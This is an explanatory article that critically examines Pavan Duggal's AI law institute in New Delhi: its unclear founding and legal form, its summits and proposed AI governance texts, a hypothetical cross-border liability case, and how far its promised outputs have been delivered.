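# Pavan Duggal's Global Artificial Intelligence Law and Governance Institute

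## What is the institute, and who runs it?

The Global Artificial Intelligence Law and Governance Institute is a New Delhi organisation that says it works on the law and regulation of artificial intelligence. Pavan Duggal, an advocate at the Supreme Court of India, founded it and is its president. The institute has appeared in public mainly as a co-organiser of the Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law and Governance (GSAIET), a one-day conference that Duggal chaired in New Delhi on 24 July 2025.

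Almost everything on record about the institute comes from Duggal, from other organisations he runs, or from trade-press articles that read like press releases. The fullest news account of the summit, Digital Terminal's *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech* (2025), is typical. It calls the event "historic" several times and cites nobody from outside the event.

Even small details vary between sources. Duggal's biography in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024), a session page of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, credits his online teaching platform with more than 31,500 students from 174 countries. A year later, GSAIET 2025's advance notice for its summit, *The Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law & Governance 2025*, gave the figure as 29,000 professionals from 170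 countries. *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, his instructor profile on the online course marketplace Udemy, cites answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok as part of the evidence that he is the world's foremost authority on AI law, but chatbots can simply repeat a person's own publicity. Such material is good evidence of what Duggal wants the institute to be, but poor evidence of its influence.

### Duggal and his other organisations

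Duggal has practised at the Supreme Court since October 1988, according to LinkedIn's *Dr. Pavan Duggal* (2023), a profile printout hosted on the ITU's website. His law firm, Pavan Duggal Associates, specialises in technology law. His Udemy profile and the summit notice call him an "Advocate", while NDTV's *Pavan Duggal*, a short author note, and Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026), a conference report, call him a "Senior Advocate". In India, that higher rank is a formal designation that the Supreme Court or a high court confers on a lawyer.

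Some of his standing is easier to check. Globethics' *Pavan Duggal* confirms that he sits on the board of Globethics, an international ethics network. His ITU biography says that the Delhi High Court appointed him amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the judges without representing either side, in a 2020 case, and it quotes the court's thanks to him from the judgment. These facts support his reputation as a cyberlaw practitioner but have no direct bearing on the institute.

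The institute is one of a large family of bodies that Duggal founded or leads. His LinkedIn profile of April 2023 gives starting dates for several of them:

| Organisation | Duggal's post | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Pavan Duggal Associates | Founder and owner | January 1998 |
| Cyberlaws.Net | President | 1998 |
| International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime and Cybersecurity | Conference director | March 2014 |
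| International Commission on Cyber Security Law | Chairman | January 2015 |
| Blockchain Law Epicentre | Chief mentor | February 2018 |
| Artificial Intelligence Law Hub | Chief executive | June 2018 |

Cyberlaw University, the online teaching platform whose student numbers vary, belongs to the same group of organizations. Duggal himself conducted 44 of its courses in 2024, according to his ITU biography.

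The institute's work is hard to tell apart from that of the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub. The summit web page *Organizers* describes both as tracking AI case law and comparing regulation around the world. Duggal is the founder and director of a third body with similar ambitions, the Institute on Cyberlaw and Artificial Intelligence. Its undated web page lists research, training and policy advice under "Proposed Activities". Duggal does not explain why AI law needs all three bodies or how they divide the work.

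### When did it begin?

No document gives a founding date, and the evidence only narrows it to between the end of May 2024 and July 2025.

Duggal's April 2023 LinkedIn profile does not list the institute among his positions. His biography for an ITU session on AI regulation, held on 31 May 2024, also omits it. The second omission is more significant because the biography runs to several thousand words and names about ten bodies that he founded or helps to lead, even a legal clinic at a college. An institute for AI law would also have been the obvious affiliation for that session, but Duggal appeared as chief executive of the AI Law Hub. The institute appears in the notice for the July 2025 summit, with Duggal as "Founder & President".

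The institute's absence from a biography doesn't prove that it didn't yet exist, because Duggal has continued to leave it out of shorter biographies. The NDTV note and Outlook India's *Pavan Duggal* don't mention it, though both credit him with at least 37 years of practice, which dates them to about October 2025 or later if the count starts in October 1988. Another undated profile, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, credits him with 200 books, which suggests it was written before he released his 201st at the 2025 summit. The institute's absence from that profile is weak evidence of when it was founded, because the profile's list of affiliations also omits the AI Law Hub, which had existed for years by then.

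Duggal may have set the institute up before mid-2024 without advertising it, but no public trace of it from that time has been found. The summit publicity is the earliest datable evidence that it existed.

### Legal form, address and money

An Indian non-profit usually takes the form of a trust, a registered society or a non-profit company under section 8 of the Companies Act 2013. The institute's publicity mentions none of these forms and gives no registration number. Web and news searches for its name found no website of its own and no registration record, but such searches could easily miss an entry in an official register of companies, societies or trusts.

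None of the published contact details belong to the institute itself. The advance notice gives Duggal's two personal email addresses, and another summit page, *About GSAIET 2025*, gives an AI Law Hub email address and the law firm's website. Neither gives a postal address for the institute, so its connection with New Delhi rests on Duggal's practice, his firm and the location of the events. The publicity also gives no details of staff, budget or funders. Entry to the 2025 summit was free and the notice invited enquiries about sponsorship, but the organisers did not publish who paid for the event.

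When the International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers, launched an AI institute with a similar purpose, the first announcements named the parent organisation, the two presidents behind the project and the first director, Farzana Dudhwala (Global Legal Post, *IBA launches Artificial Intelligence Institute to focus on responsible AI governance*). For Duggal's institute, the only comparable public information is Duggal's own involvement.

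Without a registration record or accounts, an outsider cannot tell whether the institute is separate from Duggal's firm and his other organisations or is another name for their work. This does not make the institute improper, since a lawyer may run a project under an institutional name without incorporating it, and many small policy groups begin that way.

### One institute or two?

The institute's publicity abbreviates its name as both GAILGI and GALGI, which drops the "I" of "AI". The *Organizers* page uses GAILGI in its heading and GALGI in the sentence directly below, and the summit notice also mixes the two. Both plainly refer to the same body.

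A third abbreviation, GAALGI, is harder to explain. It stands for the Global AI Accountability Law and Governance Institute and appears in publicity for the 2026 events. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse on AI*, a preview of a forum that Duggal convened on 14 May 2026, lists the organisers as GAALGI, the AI Law Hub and Pavan Duggal Associates. The Hub and the firm had organised the 2025 summit with GAILGI.

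Duggal may have renamed the institute. GAALGI occupies the same place that GAILGI had held, and Digital Terminal's *GSAIET 2026 Brings Together Global Leaders to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) presents GAALGI as an organiser of the whole summit series, in a passage that also mentions the 2025 edition. The new word also matches a change in how Duggal presents himself, since his Udemy profile and his Outlook India note both call him "Architect, Global AI Accountability".

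The other reading is that there are two institutes. Duggal's Udemy profile has a table of his organisations, the only known text that lists both names together, and it gives each its own row. He is "Founder-President" of GAILGI, described as a centre for AI law research, and "Leader" of the accountability institute, which "connects legal frameworks with governance mechanisms". But two other versions of his biography on the same page list GAILGI and omit the accountability institute.

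The event publicity fits a renaming better, though no announcement of one has surfaced. The 2026 events are GAALGI's, so they count towards the institute's record only if the two bodies are the same.

### What the institute says it is for

The *Organizers* page describes the institute as an "international centre of excellence" for research, policy development and capacity building, meaning training. Its research is meant to follow court decisions on AI and compare how legal systems regulate it. Topics include liability, data governance, human oversight and explainability, the duty to give an intelligible reason for an automated decision. The institute also aims to write ethical standards such as fairness and non-discrimination into legal rules. The description is entirely in the past tense and refers to the institute's mission "during the Summit", as though the institute and the event were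 the same project.

The Udemy profile adds a stronger voice for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in the making of AI rules. That aim is absent from the *Organizers* page and from the eight objectives that the organisers announced for the 2025 summit:

1. Build an ethical, human-centred international system for governing AI.
2. Put into practice risk-based regulation, in which the rules grow stricter as the possible harm grows, on the model of the European Union's AI Act.
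3. Harmonise national AI laws with human rights standards and with the frameworks of the UN, UNESCO and the OECD.
4. Settle who is liable when AI causes harm, and find ways to reduce algorithmic bias.
5. Deal with the governance of quantum computing, including its consequences for encryption and national security.
6. Define the legal status of blockchain systems and of decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run themselves largely through software.
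7. Make transparency and explainability a constitutional or statutory requirement.
8. Develop ethical rules for autonomous systems in healthcare, transport and defence.

These are the objectives of a one-day event with three organisers, so they show the institute's interests but are not a charter. They are also very ambitious. The EU needed a legislature and about three years to deal with the second one for its own members.

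### What kind of document can a summit produce?

The organisers meant to pursue these aims largely through an outcome document, a statement of recommendations that a conference issues at its end on behalf of its participants. Such a document has no legal force of its own. The notice for the 2025 summit promised "an international consensus document". The organisers wrote in *Dr. Pavan Duggal's Role as Chair and Convenor* that Duggal had modelled the drafting process on treaty negotiations and would lead the drafting himself.

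The New Delhi Accord, the text that came out of the 2025 summit, differs from a treaty because no government took on an obligation under it. States make treaties by authorising negotiators, agreeing a text and then consenting to be bound by it. According to Digital Terminal, the accord collected the main recommendations that speakers had made in the summit's sessions.

Lawyers class documents like the Accord as soft law, meaning principles, declarations and guidelines that nobody can enforce but that may still influence later laws or conduct. They have influence only if someone with power chooses to use them, as when a legislator borrows a definition or a company adopts standards before any statute requires it. Although the Accord is itself non-binding, Duggal complained in his keynote at the May 2026 forum of "Principle-Fatigue", a glut of non-binding declarations on AI ethics that had failed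 to prevent harm, as reported in Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*.

### Officers, members and speakers

Duggal is the only officer of the institute whom any source identifies. The sources mention no board, secretary, research director or named fellow. The summit notice credits Duggal, as president, with galvanising "global research networks", but does not identify a network or anyone in it. No member list or membership rules have come to light, and the institute quite possibly has no members in the ordinary sense. The organisers did promise permanent working groups under its auspices, which would have given it something close to a membership.

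Duggal led most of the institute's partners as well as the institute itself. His AI Law Hub and law firm co-organised the 2025 summit, and his Cyberlaw University was the academic partner. The exception was India's law ministry, whose Department of Legislative Affairs supported the summit, according to Digital Terminal. That support does not make the department a member or sponsor of the institute. Duggal does not always use the institute to convene people on AI. His annual cyberlaw conference in November 2026 focused on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and Governance Now named Cyberlaws.Net and the law firm as the organisers.

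The long lists of names in the publicity are lists of conference speakers, and speaking there does not show that they belong to the institute. Digital Terminal counted more than 40 speakers at the 2025 summit, including Rajiv Mani, the senior civil servant in the ministry's legislative department, and Rabindra Narayan Behera, a member of parliament. Some speakers already knew Duggal from elsewhere. Christoph Stückelberger, for example, founded Globethics, on whose board Duggal sits. Alfredo Ronchi, who heads a European body called the MEDICI Framework, has no known post at the institute, though he joined the AI Law Hub's panel in 2024, spoke at the institute's summit in 2025 and appeared beside Duggal at the cyberlaw conference in 2026.

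## What rules for AI have its events proposed?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, events that the institute co-organised produced five texts proposing rules for AI, if GAALGI and the institute are the same body. Duggal's other conferences produced at least two more. Searches found no full text of the institute's five texts, only descriptions by Duggal, the organisers and the press.

| Text | Event | Organisers | What the public can read |
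|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Accord | GSAIET, 24 July 2025 | The institute, AI Law Hub, Pavan Duggal Associates | Summaries |
| Outcome document of Duggal's cyberlaw conference | New Delhi, 19–21 November 2025 | Duggal as director; no mention of the institute | Full text |
| IAAF Charter, New Delhi Compact and Universal Declaration of AI Accountability Rights | International AI Accountability Forum (IAAF), 14 May 2026 | GAALGI, AI Law Hub, Pavan Duggal Associates | Summary |
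| Global South Legal Architecture | Online dialogue, May 2026 | Duggal as convenor; no mention of the institute | Summary |
| GSAIET 2026 outcome document | GSAIET, June 2026 | GAALGI, AI Law Hub, Pavan Duggal Associates | Neither text nor contents |

### The Duggal Doctrine

In his keynote at the 2025 summit, Duggal presented ten principles that any country could use in writing an AI law. He calls them the Duggal Doctrine. His Udemy profile describes each in a sentence or two, which shows the general direction but not how a court would apply them. His book *Regulating AI Vortex: The Duggal Doctrine*, released later that year, presumably explains them in more detail.

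Three of the principles deal with liability. Algorithmic accountability makes developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) answerable for how the system works, the data it uses and its results. Supply-chain accountability extends responsibility to every company between the maker and the user. Liability attribution calls for clear rules on who is responsible for a given harm, which could include the AI system itself. Duggal wants AI to have a limited legal personality like a company's, so that there is somebody to hold liable. But an AI system without assets or insurance couldn't pay damages as a company can, and its legal personality might even help the businesses behind it avoid paying.

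Duggal's transparency principle is that people should be able to understand automated decisions that affect their rights or livelihoods. Under accountability-by-design, developers would build in audit features and ways of explaining decisions from the start. A related principle, human-centric governance, is that dignity and autonomy are non-negotiable wherever AI is used, including in hospitals, courts and elections.

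Digital sovereignty gives each country jurisdiction over AI deployed on its territory, wherever the system comes from. Cross-border accountability adds agreements between countries to recognise each other's decisions, and international arbitration for AI disputes. These aims are in tension because a government that insists on full control over every system within its borders has less reason to accept a foreign regulator's ruling.

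In the remaining principles, Duggal proposes safety boards, advance-notice procedures and global coordination similar to climate treaties to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The profile does not specify when a system would count as AGI or who should receive the notice. Duggal also wants "living" rules that officials can update without a new statute, and would have India's parliament delegate that power to the central government. That would make the law quicker to revise but reduce parliamentary scrutiny.

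Much of this was already familiar. The OECD's 2019 AI principles cover transparency, accountability and human-centred values, and the EU's AI Act turns several of the same ideas into detailed duties. Duggal's emphasis on sovereignty is more distinctive.

### The New Delhi Accord and its council

Cyberlaw Books' *Thematic Pillars of GSAIET 2025* lists the six themes of the summit that produced the New Delhi Accord: fundamental rights, liability, cybersecurity and autonomous defence, quantum and decentralised technologies, digital trade and intellectual property, and technology for lawyers and regulators. The organisers call the result "consensus-based" in Cyberlaw Books' *Outcomes and Legacy*, but they have not published a vote, a list of signatories or an account of how they settled disagreements. Digital Terminal reported, for example, that the law ministry's speaker favoured self-regulation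 with minimal enabling rules, while a member of parliament wanted AI laws urgently.

The Accord's most concrete known proposal is a Global AI Governance Council based in New Delhi. According to Duggal's Udemy profile, it would have a plenary assembly, an executive bureau and a board of scientific, ethical and technical advisers. Duggal wants the council to be affiliated with the UN, to draft model laws and to monitor AI risks. The profile has no details on who would appoint the council's members, how they would vote or who would pay for the council.

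According to the same profile, the Accord formally endorses the Duggal Doctrine. If so, Duggal, who chaired the summit and led the drafting, was responsible for a text that approved his own principles. Digital Terminal covered both the Doctrine and the Accord without mentioning an endorsement, and no participant is on record confirming one.

The *Outcome Document* (2025) of a related event, the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity, gives an idea of the form these proposals take. It is available in full on the Globethics website. In it, "the Participants" adopted 73 recommendations addressed to the conference itself, the UN and other international bodies, national governments and others. The first is that the conference should record its appreciation of Duggal. Others include a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons and an international AI ombudsperson. On liability,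 the participants urged governments to settle who is responsible, how to establish causation and who bears the burden of proof, but proposed no answers. If the Accord is similar, it is closer to an agenda for legislators than to a draft law.

### The three texts of May 2026

The texts launched at the IAAF were more ambitious. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse* had announced a single set of "New Delhi Principles on AI Accountability" at a forum lasting from 9:00 a.m. to 12:45 p.m., but Duggal unveiled three instruments. The morning also included five panel sessions, so participants can hardly have negotiated the texts line by line, and someone must have written most of the wording beforehand.

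The IAAF Charter sets up the forum as a "permanent multilateral institution" in New Delhi. Digital Terminal listed nine organs:

- a Conference of Parties
- a Governing Council
- a Doctrinal Tribunal
- an Advisory Board
- a Secretariat
- a Certification Authority
- an Observatory and Indexing Office
- an Academic and Research Council
- subsidiary bodies

The Charter reserves 12 of the Governing Council's 21 seats for member states from the Global South, which would give them a majority. It names Duggal as founder, founding chairman and chief architect, and allows dissolution only if every member agrees. The report names no government that has joined, although "multilateral" normally describes an arrangement among several governments.

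The New Delhi Compact has 42 paragraphs in four parts. It opens with 12 principles, from the primacy of human dignity to a ban on regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving a business to wherever the rules are weakest. It then lists 13 "mandatory" state duties, including creating a national AI accountability authority and requiring impact assessments, which study the harm a system might do. The rest covers recognition of the IAAF, a country ranking, steps towards a binding convention, and longer timetables for states with fewer resources.

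The Compact's most consequential duty is a reversed burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the loss. The main argument for making the company disprove the claim instead is that, with AI, the company often holds the evidence. The main argument against is that a small business using someone else's model may be unable to inspect it either, and could lose because nobody can explain what happened. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, describes a milder approach in the EU, which lets courts presume causation unless the defendant rebuts it and gives claimants rights to obtain evidence.

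Duggal's Universal Declaration of AI Accountability Rights is modelled on the style of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, like it, has 30 articles. Seven are on foundational rights such as explanation and remedy, five on the autonomy of the mind, five on communities, five on nations and peoples, three on vulnerable groups, and five on enforcement and future generations. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, argues in an Oxford white paper that there is a case for moving towards an international AI bill of human rights.

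One article rules out the defence that "the algorithm did it". California has already enacted a similar rule. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, the state's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

The three texts draw on two frameworks that Duggal released earlier in 2026, which contain the most specific rules. One rule would make people and companies more accountable the more autonomy they grant an AI system. Another would require tamper-proof logs of every decision by systems at level 3 or above on Duggal's five-level scale of autonomy. Companies would keep the logs for 24 to 84 months, and courts could use them as primary evidence. Digital Terminal also mentions a "five-tier liability stack" but does not name the tiers. By this time the Duggal Doctrine had grown beyond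 its ten principles to include 11 "foundational principles", 11 "jurisprudential doctrines" and 15 doctrines on agentic AI alone.

### Later texts

The Global South Legal Architecture came out of an online dialogue that Duggal convened later in May. Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026) does not name the institute among those responsible. The plan has three layers: a national AI statute, policies for individual sectors such as health and finance, and standards that officials keep up to date. Seven "pillars" apply to all three layers. Several concern data and culture, such as a requirement for consent before a company uses indigenous knowledge to train AI.

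The Architecture places liability for autonomous agents on whoever gets the principal benefit and exercises the principal control. It reverses the burden of proof for foreign AI providers, while the summary of the Compact doesn't limit the reversal to foreign providers. A rule limited to foreign providers would help local claimants against large foreign companies, but it might conflict with trade commitments to treat foreign and domestic businesses alike. The dialogue's participants also planned a model law and an agreement on legal assistance among Global South countries.

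GSAIET 2026 ended in June with another outcome document. Digital Terminal reported only that the document recorded "shared positions" and continued the work of the Accord. The Week (2026), an Indian news magazine, described a consensus among speakers that human oversight should stay central to AI deployment, but did not mention a document.

### A worked example: the wrong refrigerators

*The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (Duggal, 2026) illustrates the cross-border problem with an AI model trained in one country, hosted in a second, sold by a company based in a third and used by a citizen of a fourth. Duggal argues that the citizen has a remedy only in theory.

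Suppose a company in California builds an AI purchasing agent. A trading firm in India uses it to buy medical equipment for clients and lets it place orders without human approval. A clinic in Kenya asks the firm for vaccine refrigerators. The agent spends $40,000 of the clinic's money on refrigerators that do not work on Kenyan mains voltage, and the seller refuses a refund.

Duggal's principles would expose both companies to a claim. His rule on autonomy points first to the Indian firm, which let the agent spend money unsupervised, although the Californian developer decided how much independence to build in. The Architecture's test does not settle who should pay, because the firm earns the commission and sets the spending limits, while the developer earns the licence fee and can change the model. No published summary explains whether the clinic could recover the full $40,000 from either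 company, or how the companies would then divide the loss.

Lawyers elsewhere have not settled this either. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA (2026), convened a group of lawyers who asked who should bear the loss if an agent acts unexpectedly despite safeguards. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, one of the group's suggestions was that developers deal with a model's general risks and deployers with the risks of the particular use. On that approach, a missing voltage check seems more like the Indian firm's responsibility.

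**Who must prove what?** Under the Compact, the companies would carry a burden of proof that normally falls on the clinic. The clinic would presumably still have to show that it lost money and that the agent placed the order. The summary doesn't specify whether the companies would then have to disprove fault, causation or both. If the agent counted as level 3 or above, its logs should show whether it ignored the right voltage or never received it. But it is unclear which company has to keep the logs and what a court should conclude if they are missing. Neither company could escape liability by blaming the agent, but they could perhaps argue that the clinic's order was ambiguous.

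Duggal's doctrine of "Sovereign AI Accountability" gives regulatory power to the country where a system is deployed. If a firm runs an AI agent in India and a clinic uses it in Kenya, that could be either country. The power to regulate a system also does not determine which court hears a private claim. Arbitration would avoid the problem only if the parties agreed to it, and the clinic may have no contract with the developer. No published description of the Charter's Doctrinal Tribunal gives it power over private disputes.

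Today the clinic would probably start with its contract with the Indian firm, since the contract may name a court and a governing law. If the clinic won in Kenya, it might still need an Indian or Californian court to enforce the judgment. Duggal's proposals describe this problem correctly, but the published versions do not solve it.

### What would make these texts law?

None of the texts is binding. States could make one binding by turning it into a treaty, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The Architecture is open for states to sign, but no state is known to have done so. A legislature could also copy provisions into a statute without waiting for other countries. In the refrigerator case, a Kenyan law reversing the burden of proof would help the clinic more in a Kenyan court than non-binding declarations would.

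Another route is adoption by a body that already has authority. In 2025, UN members used a resolution to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. Such a resolution can set up UN bodies, which sending a document to the UN cannot do, but it usually cannot impose liability rules on countries.

India has not adopted Duggal's approach. Its AI governance guidelines create no new penalties or offences and rely on existing data protection, criminal and consumer protection laws to address harm, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Six days after the Compact's launch, New Kerala's *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026) reported that Duggal was still calling for a dedicated Indian law and a national AI accountability authority.

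### The other New Delhi declaration

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which governments endorsed in 2026, came from the Indian government's AI Impact Summit that February and is not one of Duggal's texts. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) gave the first total of 88 countries and organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later put the total at 91. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since reached 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

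The names are easy to confuse. The United States, Japan and most of Europe are among the endorsers of the February declaration, but no government is known to have adopted the Accord or the Compact. Duggal's publicity adds to the confusion. Digital Terminal's report on the Architecture lists all three as instruments "already adopted by the Global South".

The government declaration covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and security. It has no rules on liability or the burden of proof, and it describes its main initiatives as voluntary. Duggal's texts cover who should answer for harm in much more detail, but they lack the governments' backing.

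That difference is a large part of the case for soft law. Governments that would never accept common liability rules can still agree on a general direction, and the February list includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Officials told NDTV that they expected the voluntary approach to widen participation, especially among developing economies. Soft law can also lead to binding law. The 1948 human rights declaration, which was not a treaty, shaped national constitutions and the two binding covenants that the UN adopted in 1966.

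Duggal's texts start from a weaker position than that declaration, which the UN General Assembly had adopted. They could still be useful, since a sound rule on keeping an agent's logs can be worth copying without 90 governments behind it. Duggal calls his framework enforceable "in the sense that it translates aspiration into doctrine", but a doctrine is enforceable only once a court or regulator has the power to apply it. Lawmakers would first need to read the rule, and a parliamentary drafter who wanted to borrow the Compact's reversed burden of proof would find a description of it in the trade press, but not the paragraph itself.

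## What has it done beyond announcements and conferences?

The institute's events took place, and the published programmes list real speakers, including senior Indian officials. No independent source confirms that the institute has finished any other work. The organisers say that the 2025 summit led to a book, signed agreements and standing working groups, but they have not published an ISBN for the book or named the agreements' signatories or the groups' members. Most of what Duggal promised in 2026 is not yet due, but two deadlines have passed with no public sign of delivery.

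### What became of the 2025 promises?

Before the summit, the organisers listed its intended results in GSAIET's *The Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law & Governance 2025*. Afterwards, on the "Outcomes and Legacy" page at Cyberlaw Books, they listed much the same results as achieved.

| Promised before the summit | Organisers' later account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
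| Outcome document tabled at the UN, G20 and OECD | Submitted to all three | Press report that the summit produced the Accord; no known acknowledgement from a recipient |
| Proceedings volume with an ISBN | Released | None found; the organisers give no title or number |
| Memoranda of understanding | Signed during the summit | None found; the organisers name no signatory |
| Directory of participating institutions | Compiled | No copy found |
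| Working groups on AI liability, quantum technology law and digital rights | Formally established | None found; the organisers name no member, meeting or paper |

The organisers wrote at least part of their later account of the summit by changing the tense of the earlier one. In *About GSAIET 2025*, the summit "is poised" to bring lawyers and officials together and produce "tangible and enduring outputs". The version GSAIET posted afterwards has nearly the same sentences in the past tense and no new detail about the outputs. Busy organisers often update websites this way, but the later account is weak evidence that anyone checked the promised outputs against finished work.

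Quoting an ISBN would be the quickest way to show that the book exists, because each ISBN identifies one edition. It would not show that the papers were peer reviewed, because the agencies that issue ISBNs do not judge content. In *Dr. Pavan Duggal's Role as Chair and Convenor*, the organisers call Duggal the book's "Principal Author", an odd term for a collection of other people's papers, which would normally have an editor.

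The proceedings are not among the dozen published and forthcoming books on AI and related technology listed in Duggal's Udemy profile. The profile gives his total as 203 books but identifies only the 201st and 202nd by number, so the 203rd could conceivably be the proceedings. In June 2026 Digital Terminal reported plans for an ISBN-registered volume from the second summit but did not mention the first one.

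A memorandum of understanding is usually a short, non-binding statement that two organisations intend to work together. The parties often keep the text private but announce the partnership, because publicity is one of its purposes. No partner of the institute is known to have announced one.

The working groups would be the best evidence of continuing work. In March 2026 Duggal released a framework on liability for AI agents, an obvious subject for the liability group, but Digital Terminal credits it to him alone. The Global South Legal Architecture, adopted that May, set up two new working groups, one for scholars and practitioners and one for government ministries. Digital Terminal's report on the Architecture does not mention the three older groups.

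The organisers also say Duggal chaired a round table that produced a "roadmap" for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. No copy has been found. Digital Terminal lists six sessions for the 2025 summit, and none is such a round table, though one covered quantum law along with the metaverse, decentralised technology and legal software.

These things may exist even though they were not found. Library catalogues and ISBN registers have not been checked, and a book with a small print run might appear only there. Memoranda and minutes may never go online. The organisers could remove most of the doubt by publishing the book's ISBN, one partner's name and a list of working-group members.

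### Did the Accord reach the UN, G20 and OECD?

The organisers' accounts differ on where the Accord was sent. Cyberlaw Books says it went to the UN, the G20 and the OECD. Duggal's Udemy profile lists the secretariats of the UN, SAARC (the South Asian regional association) and ASEAN (its Southeast Asian counterpart). Both could be true if the organisers sent it to all five, but neither gives a date, a named recipient or a reference number.

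Anyone can send a document to the UN, but the advance notice promised that the Accord would be tabled there. To have it circulated as an official UN document, the organisers would normally need a member state to request it, and it would then carry a number that anyone could look up. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the organisers would have to submit the Accord to whichever government held the presidency that year. Uma Kalkar, whom GSAIET lists as an OECD policy adviser, spoke at the 2025 summit, but that is not evidence that the OECD received the Accord.

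Web searches found outcome documents from Duggal's older International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity, but not the Accord. The ITU's website for the WSIS Forum, a regular UN meeting on digital policy, holds the 2022 document. A Globethics repository holds the 2023 document, and Globethics also hosts the 2025 one. Confirming that the Accord is absent from the repository and the recipients' own sites would require searching them directly. Even a copy on a UN site would show only that the agency had received and filed it.

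### Which of the 2026 promises are overdue?

Duggal attached dates to most of his 2026 promises, so they are easier to check. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Promise | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the IAAF's advisory board | Within weeks of 14 May 2026 | Overdue; no names found |
| Drafting committee for the Global South model law | By the end of June 2026 | Date passed; no members named in the known coverage |
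| IAAF contribution to the UN Secretary-General's work on AI | During 2026 | Not overdue until 31 December |
| Public consultation on the method for the accountability index | During 2026 | Not overdue until 31 December |
| Global South model law | About February 2027 | Not yet due |
| First IAAF Conference of Parties and first index | 14 May 2027 | Not yet due |
| Legal-assistance compact open for signature | By late May 2027 | Not yet due |
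| Proceedings volume from GSAIET 2026 | No date given | Cannot be late |

The clearest delay is in announcing the advisory board's members, which is about half a year late. Duggal wants the board to include former heads of state from four regions, former supreme court judges, Nobel laureates and former senior figures from the UN and OECD. A web search and two news searches found no names. People of that rank take time to recruit, and Duggal may have signed some up privately.

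It is less clear whether the drafting committee was formed. It was to have 15 to 21 members, balanced by region and subject, within 30 days of the Architecture's adoption. Digital Terminal's report on the June summit mentions "continuing work on model legislative frameworks", which may be the same project, but does not mention a committee. A search specifically for its members might still find them. The nine-month target for the model law was only a preference, so a delay of a few weeks would not mean much.

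The accountability index has the tightest schedule. It is supposed to rank countries on five weighted "pillars", which Digital Terminal does not name. A country with strict AI laws but little enforcement could rank much higher if the index gave more weight to legislation than to court cases or penalties. The consultation is therefore worth having, but closing it on 31 December would leave only four and a half months to collect the data, score the countries and publish the ranking.

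A Conference of Parties is normally a meeting of states that have joined an agreement, as at the annual UN climate talks. No state is known to have joined the IAAF. Unless some do by May, its first Conference of Parties will be another conference of invited speakers. Duggal's promise about the legal-assistance compact is easier to keep, because he promised only to open it for signature within twelve months, which he can do even if no government signs.

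### Who attended, and did they endorse anything?

The events are the best-documented part of the institute's record. For the 2025 summit, Digital Terminal named 39 speakers besides Duggal, and the organisers listed 32 including him. The two lists together contain 44 people, which fits the claim of more than 40. They include professors from three of the Indian Institutes of Technology, the Leiden computer scientist Jaap van den Herik and Axel Lehmann, a former chairman of Credit Suisse. The 2026 summit seems to have been smaller, since Digital Terminal named only 15 speakers, including Duggal.

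India's law ministry has taken a steady interest. Rajiv Mani, the secretary of its Legislative Department, reportedly opened both summits. Manoj Kumar, an additional secretary in the department, is on the organisers' speaker list for 2025, and Digital Terminal reported that he attended the IAAF and the online dialogue in May 2026. The department drafts the government's bills, so their participation is useful to Duggal. Digital Terminal did not explain whether the department's support for the 2025 summit meant money, staff or only Mani's participation.

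None of this shows that the officials support Duggal's texts. Mani, who had favoured self-regulation in 2025, reportedly urged binding legal frameworks in 2026. He may have changed his mind, or the short press summaries may have left out qualifications in his speeches. Neither report describes him endorsing the Accord. Officials often speak at outside conferences, and they may accept an invitation before seeing the document the organisers will issue at the end. Duggal's Udemy profile describes the Accord itself as "backed by" the department, but Digital Terminal had reported support only for the event.

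Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, is the best-known foreign politician linked to the IAAF. Digital Terminal reported that he was on a panel about international trends, but did not quote him or specify whether he took part in person or online. His place on the panel does not show that he agreed with any of Duggal's proposals. No account from Benifei's side has been found, but his website and social media have not been checked.

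Duggal's cyberlaw conference in November 2025 has better confirmation from a participant. Globethics reported in *Urgent call for strong international AI governance at ICCC 2025* (2025) that its founder, Christoph Stückelberger, had joined three panels. It also welcomed the conference's recommendations and promised to use them in its work with policymakers and universities. This is an endorsement, but Duggal sits on the Globethics board, and the article does not mention the institute. Stückelberger and Globethics' executive director, Fadi Daou, were both listed as speakers at the institute's own summit in July 2025, but no similar article about it has surfaced.

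### Has anyone used the texts?

No known bill, court ruling or UN paper cites the Accord or the IAAF texts. Ruling one out would take a proper search of parliamentary, court and UN databases. The IAAF texts are also less than seven months old, and few legislatures or courts would take up a new proposal that quickly.

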